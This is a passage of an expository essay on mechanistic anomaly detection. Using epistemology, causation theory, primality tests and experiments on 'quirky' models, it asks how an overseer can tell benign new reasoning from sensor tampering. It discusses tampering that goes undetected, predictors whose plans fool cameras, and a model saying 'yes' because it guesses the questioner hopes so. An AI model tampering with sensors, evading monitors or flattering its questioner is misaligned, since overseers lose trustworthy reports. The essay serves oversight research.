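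In their example, Smith looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is one near the house. The process that produced her belief belongs to several types. It is a case of vision, and of judging a tree by the shape of its leaves. It is also a case of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, because the window is solid, though transparent. People who try to identify trees behind solid obstructions are usually wrong. We can't use reliabilism to decide whether Smith's belief is justified until somebody specifies which type counts.

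Conee and Feldman set three requirements for a solution, and all of them carry over to a detector:

- The choice of type must follow a principle. In the vault, this rules out choosing "a barrier stopped the thief" for the foam and "the diamond stayed put" for the money because we already know that both rescues were good.
- The verdicts must be defensible. A detector should pass good defences and flag thefts.
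- The rule must not smuggle in the evaluation it is supposed to deliver. A theory with only two types of process, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", might classify beliefs correctly, but it would be reliabilism in name only. A detector with two mechanisms called "honest" and "dishonest" would have the same fault.

They also deny that there is one naturally correct level of description. Someone who boils a pot of water at sea level has boiled water at that pressure, boiled water, and boiled a liquid. All three describe what physically happened in the pot.

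Using the most specific description available doesn't help reliabilism either. Suppose that Smith and Jones both see a leaf with a distinctive number of notches and conclude that it is from an elm. Smith knows elms. Jones divides the number of notches by six, gets nine, and believes for no good reason that nine is the magic number for elms. Only elms have such leaves, so the process of forming that belief from that exact sight is perfectly reliable for both of them, even though only Smith has a good reason for it. In the vault case, the most specific description has the opposite problem. No two nights are exactly alike, so the detector would flag every night.

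Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". Later philosophers have been more hopeful, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes several of their answers. Beebe starts from the broadest class of processes that use a given procedure, and narrows it only if narrowing makes a statistical difference. In the vault, this would mean narrowing the description only if that changed how often the diamond was really safe. But in a clean training set the diamond is always safe, so no narrowing changes that rate, and we would be left with the broadest description, that the cameras showed a diamond.

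Olsson starts from a study in which psychologists asked people to name objects. At least 530 of 540 answers used the same middle-level word, such as "dog" instead of "animal" or "labrador". He suggests that people may agree similarly about how somebody formed a belief, and experiments by Jönsson support him. People might well agree on "a barrier stopped the thief" too. That would give the owner a principled way to choose a description for familiar defences, but the ordinary word for the fifth rescue is "bribe", and she has no ordinary word for the device in the sixth.

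Reliabilists have also developed an account that resembles Xu's list of permitted mechanisms, though they offered it in reply to objections other than the generality problem. On this account, people keep mental lists of approved and disapproved processes and judge a belief by which list contains its process or a similar one. One of those objections involves Norman, an imaginary clairvoyant whose power is completely reliable although he has no evidence that he has it. Most people judge the belief it gives him unjustified, presumably because clairvoyance resembles other suspect powers on their disapproved lists. A reliable new defence could be rejected for the same reason if it resembled a known trick.

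The owner has an easier task than the reliabilist. She needs a rule for one vault, not for every belief anyone could hold, and she can choose a description that is slightly too fine if she prefers false alarms to misses. She still has to defend a level of description whenever she calls a reason "the same," but the generality problem doesn't show that detection is impossible.

### A copy with every atom in place

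In the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano concluded that the normal reason fails for the atom-perfect replica, because the arrangement of atoms survived by the robber's design rather than by resisting small disturbances.

What the owner has lost depends on what she wanted. If she wanted a hard, brilliant stone of a certain size, she still has one. But if she wanted her grandmother's diamond, it is gone, and no examination of the copy could reveal that. The difference matters more because the diamond stands for a person. A perfect copy of a patient would be just as healthy as the patient, but many people would say that the patient had been lost.

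Even an owner who doesn't mind the swap might want it flagged. The diamond ordinarily stays on its pedestal without anyone's help, but on the night of the swap a robber chose what to leave there, and could have left a lump of glass.

The flag also depends on when the explanation starts. Once the copy is in place, its atoms resist small disturbances just as the original's did. An explanation of the next day's footage is therefore normal if it starts that morning, but it has to include the robber if it starts the evening before. Weatherson makes a related point about beliefs in *The Temporal Generality Problem*. Even before anyone asks what type of process produced a belief, there is more than one particular process to choose from. Conee and Feldman acknowledge in a note that a process of seeing could begin at an object, at the skin or where conscious experience begins, but say that their argument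 doesn't depend on which.

### A heist in which nothing moves

In Charlie Steiner's staged heist, the thief forges evidence that a diamond was swapped and that its owner covered up the swap. The diamond loses much of its value even though he never touches it.

The description has to cover more than the vault. Describing the vault in finer detail wouldn't help, because every atom in it is where it was. The stone normally keeps its price because buyers trust that it is genuine, and they no longer do. So choosing a level of description involves deciding how much of the world to include as well as how closely to look at it.

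This loss doesn't seem to be a failure of the detector, because the monitored outcome was that the diamond is in the vault, and it is. If the owner had commissioned monthly valuations, the next one would have been lower, and she would have noticed the loss without an anomaly detector. She would need one if the thief also bribed the valuer, because the valuation would then stay high for a new reason.

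### Foam in front of a lock

Now suppose the vault has both foam and the old lock. A thief with a crowbar gets stuck in the foam and never reaches the lock, which would have stopped him anyway. It isn't obvious whether the diamond is safe because of the foam or because of the lock.

Sayan (2019) quotes a similar example from Michael McDermott. Somebody catches a cricket ball flying towards a brick wall with a window behind it. Did the catch prevent the ball from hitting the window? We might answer that the window was never in danger, and we could say the same about the diamond. But something stopped the thief before he touched the lock.

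Philosophers call this kind of case pre-emption, because one cause acts before another can. It is a problem for the simple theory that one event causes another if the other would not have happened without it. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, explains it with equations. Assassin poisons Victim's coffee, but if he hadn't, Backup would have done it:

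- A = 1 (Assassin poisons the coffee)
- B = not A (Backup does so only if Assassin doesn't)
- D = A or B (Victim dies if either of them does)

If we set A to 0, B becomes 1 and D is still 1. Victim would have died anyway, yet we judge that Assassin caused the death.

For the vault, let F be 1 if there is foam, L be 1 if there is a lock, and S be 1 if the diamond is safe. Then S = F or L. If we remove only the foam or only the lock, S is still 1. Under the simple theory, neither therefore gets credit, even though the diamond would be gone if we removed both.

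David Lewis, who developed the best-known theory of this kind, tried several repairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains one with an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. Lewis compares this with a case in which Billy is absent. Suzy's rock follows the same course, but now the bottle would not have shattered without her throw, so her throw counts as the cause in the original case too. By the same test, the foam counts as the cause of the diamond's safety. In a vault with no lock, the foam would stop the thief in exactly the same way, and the diamond would be lost without it.

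Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, proposes testing instead whether changes to one event would change whether, when or how another happens. If Suzy's rock is heavier, the bottle breaks differently, but a heavier rock from Billy makes almost no difference. The test applies less directly to the vault, because a diamond that nobody steals sits there in the same way however thick the foam is. But Lewis also accepts chains of influence. The foam affects where the thief is at midnight, and that affects the diamond, since a thief already past the lock would take it. The foam therefore counts as the cause, while the lock has no such chain because the thief never reaches it.

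When two events at the same moment would each be enough to produce an outcome, both may count as its causes. Schaffer argues in *Overdetermining Causes* that when two rocks shatter a window at once, each throw is a cause. On this view, a thief held by the foam and the lock at once would have been stopped partly by a familiar mechanism.

So at least two of Lewis's tests credit the new defence, and a detector that required the actual cause to be familiar would flag a night on which the old lock would have been enough. It may be a mistake to make the detector depend on such verdicts at all. Hitchcock suspects that our judgments about what caused a particular event rest on various considerations that favour different verdicts, rather than on a single coherent concept. Hitchcock had argued earlier, in *Of Humean Bondage* (2003), that philosophers should describe the many ways in which events are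 connected instead of looking for "the" causal relation.

The owner can record both that the foam stopped the thief and that the lock would have done so if the foam had not. If she records only that the lock kept the diamond safe, she will be counting a test of the lock that never took place.

### Three ways to fix the level

An overseer could choose how finely to describe a reason based on the nearest cause of the readings, what the explanation must include to account for the training data, or what she values. The table shows how each criterion applies to the three difficult cases.

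| Level fixed by | Perfect replica | Staged heist | Foam in front of a lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest shared cause of the readings | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| What the training data force into the explanation | Raises a flag | Passes | Depends on what it means to drop a mechanism |
| What the overseer values | Depends on the owner | Raises a flag | Passes |

The search for the "nearest" cause needs a stopping point. The nearest cause of the picture on the owner's screen is the signal in the cable, which may look ordinary even when somebody has hacked the camera. If we go back too far, we reach the absence of thieves, and every defence counts as new. Christiano's two-sensor rule stops at the latest cause that the sensors share. This choice is principled and doesn't label any mechanism good or bad, so it meets two of Conee and Feldman's requirements. The rule also passes all six rescues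 if we judge them by the readings at the end of the night. Its verdicts are less satisfactory for an owner whose grandmother's diamond has been swapped for a replica, because the replica is a real diamond and affects every sensor as the original did.

On the strict view, the overseer sets the level of detail indirectly, by choosing ε, the share of the effect that a sub-explanation may leave unexplained. A detail counts if no permitted sub-explanation can omit it. Every good picture in training depended on the atoms staying where they were, so the detector has to keep that step. It can drop the robber's skill, which played no part in training, and so it flags the replica. It doesn't flag the staged heist, because buyers' opinions don't affect what the sensors show.

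But ε alone doesn't determine how finely to divide the mechanisms. Suppose barriers account for 2% of the good outcomes in training and ε is 0.1%. If "barrier" is a single mechanism, the detector can't drop it, and a new case passes. If we divide it into ten equally common kinds, each accounts for 0.2% and still passes. If we divide it into twenty, each accounts for 0.1%, and the detector flags all of them, even though the nights and the barriers are the same.

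We might be able to use the predictor's own computation to decide how to divide reasons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a neural network contains an idealised explanation of its own behaviour. They use three levels that the vision scientist David Marr distinguished: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. In their view, a faithful explanation has to match the model's algorithm step by step, not just produce the same outputs.

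If they are right, the question has an answer for each predictor. One predictor might represent any obstacle between the thief and the diamond with a single internal variable, so that foam and locks share a mechanism. Another might have separate circuits for foam and locks. A detector could then pass the foam with the first predictor and flag it with the second, even if both forecast the same footage. This is a principled way to choose the level of description, but it makes the verdict depend on how a network happened to learn about obstacles, which may have little to do with whether the owner should worry. Conee and Feldman would probably add that a single computation can carry out several procedures at once, some broader than others, as with the pot of water.

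The detector can drop the foam in front of the lock, because the foam was absent from training, but it cannot drop the lock. The result also depends on what dropping the foam means. If the detector works out what the predictor would forecast without the foam, the thief reaches the lock, the lock holds and the case passes. If the detector looks only at the steps the predictor actually used that night, the lock may not be among them, and if it isn't, the detector raises a flag.

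The version that passes the foam also passes a worse case. Suppose the lock stops the thief while the vault covers the live camera picture with old footage of the diamond. The diamond is still there, so the live picture would have looked the same. A detector that computes what the predictor would forecast without the old footage gets a good picture and raises no flag. The owner would surely want to know about the footage, because it could hide the next theft. A detector that requires the picture to come from light reflecting off the diamond flags this case and still passes the foam.

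The third option, fixing the level by what the overseer values, gives the most natural verdicts. All six rescues pass, the staged heist doesn't, and whether the replica passes depends on why the owner wanted the diamond. But a detector that could check directly whether the owner still had what she valued wouldn't need normal reasons, so the option comes close to the smuggling that Conee and Feldman forbid.

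They also give an example of how an evaluator's interests can point to the wrong process. Jones sees Smith identify a bird after a brief glimpse in poor light, and concludes that she can't know what it is. Smith actually recognised the bird by its song, a possibility Jones hadn't considered. Similarly, an owner who thinks about locks may judge the vault by its lock, even on a night when the vault paid the thief to leave.

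People's expectations also affect what they call the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causation describes flowers that die because nobody waters them. They would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen had watered them, but people blame only the gardener, because watering them was his job. Someone who described the reasons for a monitored outcome in this way might see no change when a defence did its expected job, but would notice an equally safe defence that was unexpected.

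Her values are more useful earlier, when she decides what to measure. If she cares about the price, she can add a valuation. If she cares that the stone is her grandmother's, she needs sensors that follow it continuously, and an explanation of their readings that starts before the thief arrives. Another test of the stone won't help, since a perfect copy would have the same weight, flaws and engraving.

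## Correct answers reached by a new route, and whether routes can be told apart

An AI system that answers questions raises the same difficulty as the vault. If the overseer can't check an answer directly, she trusts it because of the method that produced earlier answers. A new method may be just as reliable, or it may give the right answer now and a wrong one later.

A model that has learned to simplify fractions by dividing both numbers by their largest common factor reduces 16/64 to 1/4. It could also get 1/4 by halving both numbers four times or by crossing out the sixes. Halving is slower but sound, while crossing out digits can give wrong answers, such as 1/9 instead of 1/3 for 13/39. A detector that had seen only division by the largest common factor would flag both alternatives, and the answer wouldn't help anyone choose between them because both give 1/4.

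### Old methods on new inputs

In the interview with Filan, Xu did not want to flag the model that adds larger numbers than it has ever seen, or the journalist that describes an unprecedented coup from its camera footage. Both apply a familiar method to an unfamiliar case, as does a model that reduces 1,600/6,400 by dividing both numbers by 1,600.

A model can also solve a familiar problem by a new route. It might see 16/64 many times in training and later reduce it to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. A detector that looked only at inputs would flag the large fraction and miss the crossed-out sixes, when it should do the opposite.

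Telling two routes apart requires first deciding how finely to describe a method. The description "remove something the two numbers share" covers both dividing by a common factor and crossing out a shared digit.

### Two honest ways to say yes

Christiano's Alignment Research Center post on anomaly detection lists several behaviours that a language model could produce by more than one mechanism. In one example, someone asks the model whether at least one of two propositions is true, and it outputs "yes". It may do so because it evaluates the first proposition as true or because it evaluates the second as true.

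Suppose that in every training question the first proposition was the true one, as in "Is Paris the capital of France, or is 51 prime?" Later somebody asks, "Is Lyon the capital of France, or is 53 prime?" An honest "yes" now depends on arithmetic instead of geography. Christiano offers such cases as exercises for researchers trying to build a detector that flags the change. A successful detector would give the questioner a false alarm, because she only wanted to know whether at least one proposition was true.

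The model might also say "yes" because it guesses that the questioner hopes for a "yes". That route is also new, so a detector that flags whatever is new flags both this answer and the honest one about 53. The questioner can prevent the false alarm on the honest answer by including many training questions in which only the second proposition is true. But she can do this only because she knows about both honest routes in advance, so the fix doesn't work for sound methods that nobody has thought of yet.

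In another of Christiano's cases, a model gives the time of one event as 12:03pm and of another as 12:04pm. The model may represent the events as a minute apart, or it may represent the second as scheduled by somebody for almost exactly 24 hours after the first. The difference doesn't affect the times of day, but it matters a great deal if someone then asks for the date.

### The clock and the pizza

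Researchers have also compared routes in small networks that do modular addition, which wraps round as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping round at 59. They concluded that networks could learn different algorithms from the same training data.

Both algorithms start by spacing the numbers evenly around a circle. The number a is at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number that the network learns in training.

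- The clock algorithm adds the angles of a and b and finds the number at the resulting angle. It gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.
- The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it is in. The score is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

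The extra factor in the pizza score is a weakness because it shrinks to zero when the two numbers sit opposite each other. On a 12-hour dial, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10.

A single circle is imprecise even with the clock algorithm. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which the right answer is 13 but 12 and 14 also get high scores. A network therefore does the same addition on several circles with different values of k and combines the scores.

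To tell the algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score for the correct answer depends on the difference between the two numbers. Their scale runs from 0, where the difference accounts for all the variation in that score, to 1, where it accounts for none. Attention is the component of a transformer that sets how much weight each input gets. They measured 0.85 for a network with ordinary attention and 0.17 for one with constant attention, as they would expect from the pizza algorithm. When they kept only one of the constant-attention network's circles, it got 32.8% of the sums right and failed completely at particular differences. With three circles, it got 91.4% right.

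This comparison is between two networks, but a detector has to compare two cases within one network. The experiment with the circles suggests that routes can vary within a network too. If one circle fails on a pair of numbers, the correct answer must depend on the others. A sufficiently fine-grained detector might flag a correct sum just because a different circle supplied most of the score.

### One algorithm or two

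Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms in practice. They describe a typical neuron in the first layer as the sum of two waves, one that depends on a and one that depends on b:

cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + ψ)

Here n is the number at which addition wraps round, f is the neuron's frequency, and φ and ψ shift the two waves. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron of a group, the group represents the pairs of numbers as points on a flat disc, which is the pizza. If φ and ψ are independent, the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

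Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock and one they had published as a pizza, and found nearly the same disc in the first layer of each. Results from hundreds of other networks supported this, and the team concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a common algorithm in clock and pizza networks, despite their "low level differences". According to the paper, both approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5.

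In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) still treat the clock and the pizza as different, and they found no pizzas among their networks, which add numbers modulo 31. They warn against relying on how well a formula fits, because the clock formulas account for 81% of the variation in artificial pizza scores, and the pizza formulas account for the same share in artificial clock scores. Zhong and colleagues' test did separate the two. Every network scored above 0.97 on it, far from the values typical of a pizza.

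These results may be compatible. Sager and colleagues trained networks that receive the two numbers side by side. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained some networks of that kind, and found a torus and hardly any dependence on the difference between the numbers. They still count these networks as using the same kind of representation, because the torus can be flattened into the disc. So researchers can inspect every weight of a tiny network, and perhaps agree on what it computes, but still disagree about whether two networks use the same algorithm.

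Sager and colleagues also distinguish an algorithm from the circuit of neurons that carries it out. About 154 of the 256 neurons in a layer effectively took part after standard training, compared with about 254 after training that gave every neuron an equally strong learning signal, but the algorithm was the same. Applying the second training method to a network that had already learned to add spread the work over more neurons, while accuracy on new sums stayed above 95%. If a developer updated a model this way, a detector that compared active neurons might report a new algorithm when only the circuit had changed.

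### A number that passes for the wrong reason

People can also face the opposite problem, when two routes clearly differ but nothing in the calculation shows which one produced the result. Christiano's best example, in a later post for the Alignment Research Center, is Fermat's test for prime numbers.

To test whether a number n is prime, pick a smaller number a, called the base, and calculate the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Primes always pass, and almost every number that passes for a couple of random bases is prime. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every base.

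The smallest is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. We can see why it passes in four steps:

1. If a prime p doesn't divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p.
2. For the primes 3, 11 and 17, the exponents p − 1 are 2, 10 and 16. All three divide 560, so a⁵⁶⁰ also leaves a remainder of 1 for each prime that doesn't divide a. Multiplying by a shows that a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a.
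3. If one of the primes does divide a, both a⁵⁶¹ and a leave a remainder of 0.
4. Therefore 3, 11 and 17 all divide a⁵⁶¹ − a, and so does their product, 561.

A prime passes because it has only one prime factor, while 561 passes because 560 happens to be a multiple of 2, 10 and 16. The calculation only multiplies and takes remainders, so it uses neither fact.

Christiano compares passing Fermat's primality test to cameras showing smiling people, primes to people who really are happy, and Carmichael numbers to sensor tampering. Carmichael numbers are so rare that a random search will hardly ever find one, but a search with an extra requirement may find one easily. For example, no prime above 3 has digits that add up to a multiple of 3, because 3 divides every such number. But a search for the smallest such prime will return 561 if it counts a number as prime when it passes Fermat's test for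 every base.

A predictor could have the same flaw, correctly forecasting that an action will produce good pictures even though no part of its computation distinguishes good outcomes from tampering. Christiano finds this extremely weird and says that such a predictor in some sense "doesn't know" which of the two it is forecasting. A search that uses its forecasts could still select the tampering.

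### How a better test exposes 561

For 561, the fault is easy to find. The Miller-Rabin test relies on a fact about square roots of 1. If p is prime and x² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p, then p divides x² − 1, which equals (x − 1)(x + 1). A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, so x must leave a remainder of 1 or −1. If the divisor is composite, x can leave other remainders.

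The test looks for them by halving the exponent. Starting from 560, we get 280, 140, 70 and 35. With base 2, the remainders on division by 561 are:

| Power | 2³⁵ | 2⁷⁰ | 2¹⁴⁰ | 2²⁸⁰ | 2⁵⁶⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 1 |

Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, the number 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. If 561 were prime, the only square roots of 1 would be 1 and 560, which is −1 modulo 561, so 561 can't be prime.

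The same calculation also gives factors of 561. The number 67² − 1 is a multiple of 561 and equals 66 × 68. The largest factor that 66 shares with 561 is 33, the largest that 68 shares with it is 17, and 33 × 17 = 561.

The extra work is small, because a computer can calculate these powers anyway on the way to 2⁵⁶⁰. Ten of the 560 possible bases, including 50, fail to show that 561 is composite, but two bases chosen independently at random will both fail only about once in 3,000 attempts.

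### The conjecture that distinct mechanisms can be distinguished

ARC hopes that what happened with Fermat's test holds in general. It conjectures that for any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms, there is an efficient way to tell which one produced a given result. When Christiano wrote the post, he guessed there was "maybe a 20% chance" that some formal version of the conjecture was both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

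One reason to believe the conjecture is that he knew of no counterexamples. Several candidates looked promising, but each turned out to have an efficient test. One concerns determinants, which are numbers calculated from square grids of numbers. For a grid with two rows, the determinant is the top left entry times the bottom right, minus the top right times the bottom left. The grid with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has a determinant of 4 − 4 = 0 because the two products cancel. The grid with rows (3, 0) and (5, 0) also has a determinant of 0, but only because of where its zeros are. Replacing the nonzero entries with random numbers distinguishes the two cases, because the first determinant will almost certainly stop being 0 and the second will stay at 0.

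It would also be strange for a hidden structure to affect a computation without leaving a detectable trace, though Christiano admits that the number theory weakens this intuition. A number's factors determine whether it passes Fermat's test, even though they never appear in the calculation.

He doubts the conjecture mainly because it covers every possible computation, from number theory to neural networks, and he had never seen anything like it. The lack of a counterexample is weak evidence here too, since nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" and ARC might be tempted to redraw its categories whenever a counterexample appeared.

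If the conjecture fails for tampering, methods other than anomaly detection are affected too. ARC points out that even perfect labels for every case wouldn't help, because training can't produce a reporter that makes a distinction no efficient program can make. Studying the network's internals would fail for the same reason. Christiano's alternatives include making the sensors too robust to fool by accident, then looking for signs that the system proposing plans is trying to fool them. He notes that the prime number example doesn't easily carry over to a system that proposes plans, so deliberate tampering might still be detectable.

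The conjecture could also be true without solving the problem of benign novelty. The two honest routes to "yes" are distinct mechanisms, and Christiano uses them as his simplest example of a pair that we can separate. The questioner could use an efficient test to find out which proposition the model relied on, but she would still have to decide whether the difference mattered to her.

### A test that exists but that nobody can find

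In a comment on Christiano's post, Joe Benton distinguished the claim that an efficient test exists for the mechanisms in a given model from the claim that an efficient procedure can take the model and produce that test. For prime numbers, the test exists, but nobody had a general procedure that would take Fermat's test and return Miller-Rabin. Christiano says people had Fermat's test for many years before anyone found a test that also works on Carmichael numbers. An overseer with a new predictor needs the procedure, because she can't wait for mathematicians to study each model.

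If somebody scrambles the program that answers the either-or question, an efficient test still exists, because anyone with the key can unscramble the program and check which proposition it relied on. But finding that test without the key may be hopeless.

In his reply to Benton, Christiano accepted that no procedure could work on every program without help. But a scrambled program has to contain the key in some form, so he expects a training process able to find the program could find the key about as easily. He therefore wants a weaker result, in which the procedure receives a hint that is no harder to learn than the model.

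Prime numbers are a difficult case even by this standard. Miller-Rabin is more complicated than Fermat's test, so it may be much harder to learn. Christiano would like a hint that shows, roughly, which parts of Fermat's test to randomise. The most promising candidate is a randomised version of the AKS test, which replaces the base a with a + X, where X is an unknown. If n is prime, the coefficients of (a + X)ⁿ and a + Xⁿ leave the same remainders when divided by n. For n = 3 and a = 1, the expansion is 1 + 3X + 3X² + X³, and the two middle terms disappear because 3 divides their coefficients. For n = 561 and the same a, the coefficient of X³ leaves a remainder of 187 instead of 0, so 561 is composite. When n is large, the expansion has too many terms to write out, so the test treats some small power of X as equal to 1.

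The change from a to a + X looks like something a short hint could describe. Christiano thought it plausible that somebody could find such a description, but he didn't have one. He also cautioned that a short description might still be hard to find through training.

Benton suspected that even the existence claim doesn't hold for every computation, but he thought it had to hold for tampering if anyone was to have a chance of aligning a system that might tamper. He therefore hoped that tampering has special features a detector could use, though he wasn't sure what they would be. Looking for such features seems more promising than trying to prove the claim for every possible computation.

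### Checking the answer itself

Sometimes the overseer can ignore the route because she can verify the answer. If a model reports that 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, she can multiply the numbers, and it doesn't matter whether the model used Miller-Rabin, tried every divisor or guessed.

A claim that a number is prime takes more work, but the model can supply evidence with it. Suppose it says that 563 is prime and gives her three facts about powers of 2:

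- 2⁵⁶² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 563.
- 2²⁸¹ leaves a remainder of 562.
- 2² leaves a remainder of 4.

Since 562 = 2 × 281 and both factors are prime, the powers of 2 can't return to 1 before the 562nd. They therefore leave 562 different remainders when divided by 563, none of which shares a factor with 563. These are all the numbers from 1 to 562, so 563 has no smaller factor except 1. The overseer can check each step herself, including that 281 is prime.

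Formal verification applies the same idea to proofs. A model writes a proof in a precise language, and a small program called a proof checker accepts it only if each step follows from the rules. The checker doesn't examine how the model found the proof, so a strange new idea can't cause a false alarm. Christiano hopes to check explanations in the same way.

A proof checker confirms only the written statement. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list comes with a valid proof, because the developer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Software tests are a weaker check than proofs, and can also reject correct programs.

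A proof is even less help with the vault. Somebody could prove that the diamond is safe if the lock holds, the cameras work and nobody has replaced the stone. The checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from those assumptions, but not whether the assumptions are true. The overseer still has to rely on sensors for that, and has to ask why their readings look good.

### Comparing the answer with a slow model's

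ARC's Safe Distillation problem also avoids judging the route, because it compares the fast model's answer with the slow, trusted model's.

Treating disagreement between a fast model and a slow one as an anomaly works best when there is only one acceptable answer. Matolcsi assumes for simplicity that both models sort cases into two classes, so that developers can train the fast one to almost always agree with the slow one. Open-ended tasks can have more than one good answer. If a chess position offers two ways to force checkmate, a fast model that picks a different one from the slow model has done nothing wrong, but its move still counts as an anomaly.

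In Matolcsi's chess example, the slow model's exhaustive search takes too long for the detector to run. If each position allows 30 moves, looking ten moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means checking about 590 trillion sequences, which would take nearly 19 years at a million a second. Matolcsi doubts that anyone could match parts of a chess network to parts of such a search. Web access would make the matching harder, because an explanation of why the two models usually agree would have to include facts about what is on the web. He concludes that a trusted model doesn't help much, because the detector must still learn what is normal from examples.

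Testing for primes suggests that his objection is serious but not decisive. Trying every possible divisor up to a number's square root is slow but completely reliable. Fermat's test is fast and almost always gives the same answer, with rare exceptions including Carmichael numbers. Although no step of Fermat's test corresponds to trying a divisor, the Miller-Rabin test quickly detects the disagreement. It uses a fact about square roots that neither of the other methods uses and that mathematicians had to discover for themselves.

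## What tests on real models and real tasks have shown

Testing whether a detector can tell benign novelty from bad behaviour requires familiar good cases to fit it on, good cases that come about in a new way, and bad cases. Most experiments so far have included very few good cases that were clearly new.

### Alice and Bob

Johnston and colleagues worked with "quirky" language models, which answer a question differently depending on whose name appears in it. The model should answer as well as it can if the name is Alice, and apply a faulty rule that gives some right answers and some wrong ones if the name is Bob. In the addition task, the model judges whether a sum is correct. Bob's rule is to add one to the first digit of the true result, so with his name the model should accept 12 + 14 = 36 and reject 12 + 14 = 26. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani also used this task in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection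 via Functional Attribution* (2026).

Earlier experiments used only those two names, so a detector could succeed by noticing that "Alice" was missing. Johnston and colleagues made up 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names instead. Their experiment had three stages:

1. They trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions of every difficulty with both kinds of name.
2. They fitted detectors on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only four of the Alice-like names.
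3. They tested the detectors on the hardest quarter, using twelve other names of each kind.

A detector scores each test question by how unusual it looks. Each result is an AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen Bob-like question scores higher than a randomly chosen Alice-like one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Many of the detectors use activations, the numbers a network computes in its internal layers. One of their scores, the Mahalanobis distance, works much like Xu's widget factory. If μ is the average of the trusted activations and Σ records how they vary together, a new activation x has the distance

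√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

A deviation counts for more in a direction in which the trusted activations hardly vary. Another score, the local outlier factor, is high for a point that is more isolated than its neighbours. Other detectors use attribution, which estimates how much replacing part of the model's internal activity, for example with an average, would shift its preference for "yes" over "no". This comes a little closer to explaining why the model gave its answer.

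Some detectors are tested in an offline setting, where they also receive all the test questions in advance but aren't told which are Bob's. An overseer could work this way if she had time to collect many cases before judging any of them, but not if the first theft would ruin her.

### Results by task and model

On Mistral, the best detector that judged questions as they arrived averaged 0.852 across the tasks, and the best offline detector averaged 0.936. On Llama, the figures were 0.762 and 0.791. The table shows each task's average across detectors. An asterisk marks a task on which the model had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob.

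| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878* | 0.890 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524* |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.529* |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415* |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

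Llama's low scores marked with an asterisk aren't evidence against the detectors, because there was hardly any anomaly to find. But Llama did learn Bob's rules for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did no better than guessing on those tasks. This matters because EleutherAI, the research group behind these experiments, developed its methods on Mistral and planned to keep the Llama models as an independent check. Llama is also more capable than Mistral, but Johnston and colleagues don't know whether detection gets harder as models improve or whether this pair is just unusual.

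Switching to another detector often made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the results of two activation detectors with different scoring methods had a correlation of 0.97. Attribution was less correlated, at 0.60, and sometimes did much better. When Mistral had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 with attribution and 0.513 with activations. An overseer can find out which works on her task only if she already has examples of the bad behaviour.

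These results mainly concern the strict view, since the detectors flag whatever differs from the trusted questions. On that view, it is enough to notice that the mechanism has changed, but the results suggest that present methods cannot do even this reliably.

### Whether a hard honest question is a new reason

The closest case to benign novelty in these experiments is a hard question with an unfamiliar Alice-like name. The answer is honest, and the detector has been given no example quite like it. But the model probably answers with the same method it uses for easy questions, so the case resembles Xu's model that adds numbers larger than any it was given before. Nobody trained the models to use a second, sound method for some hard questions. The experiments therefore test for the false alarm that Xu most wanted to avoid, but not for the harder case of the foam in the corridor.

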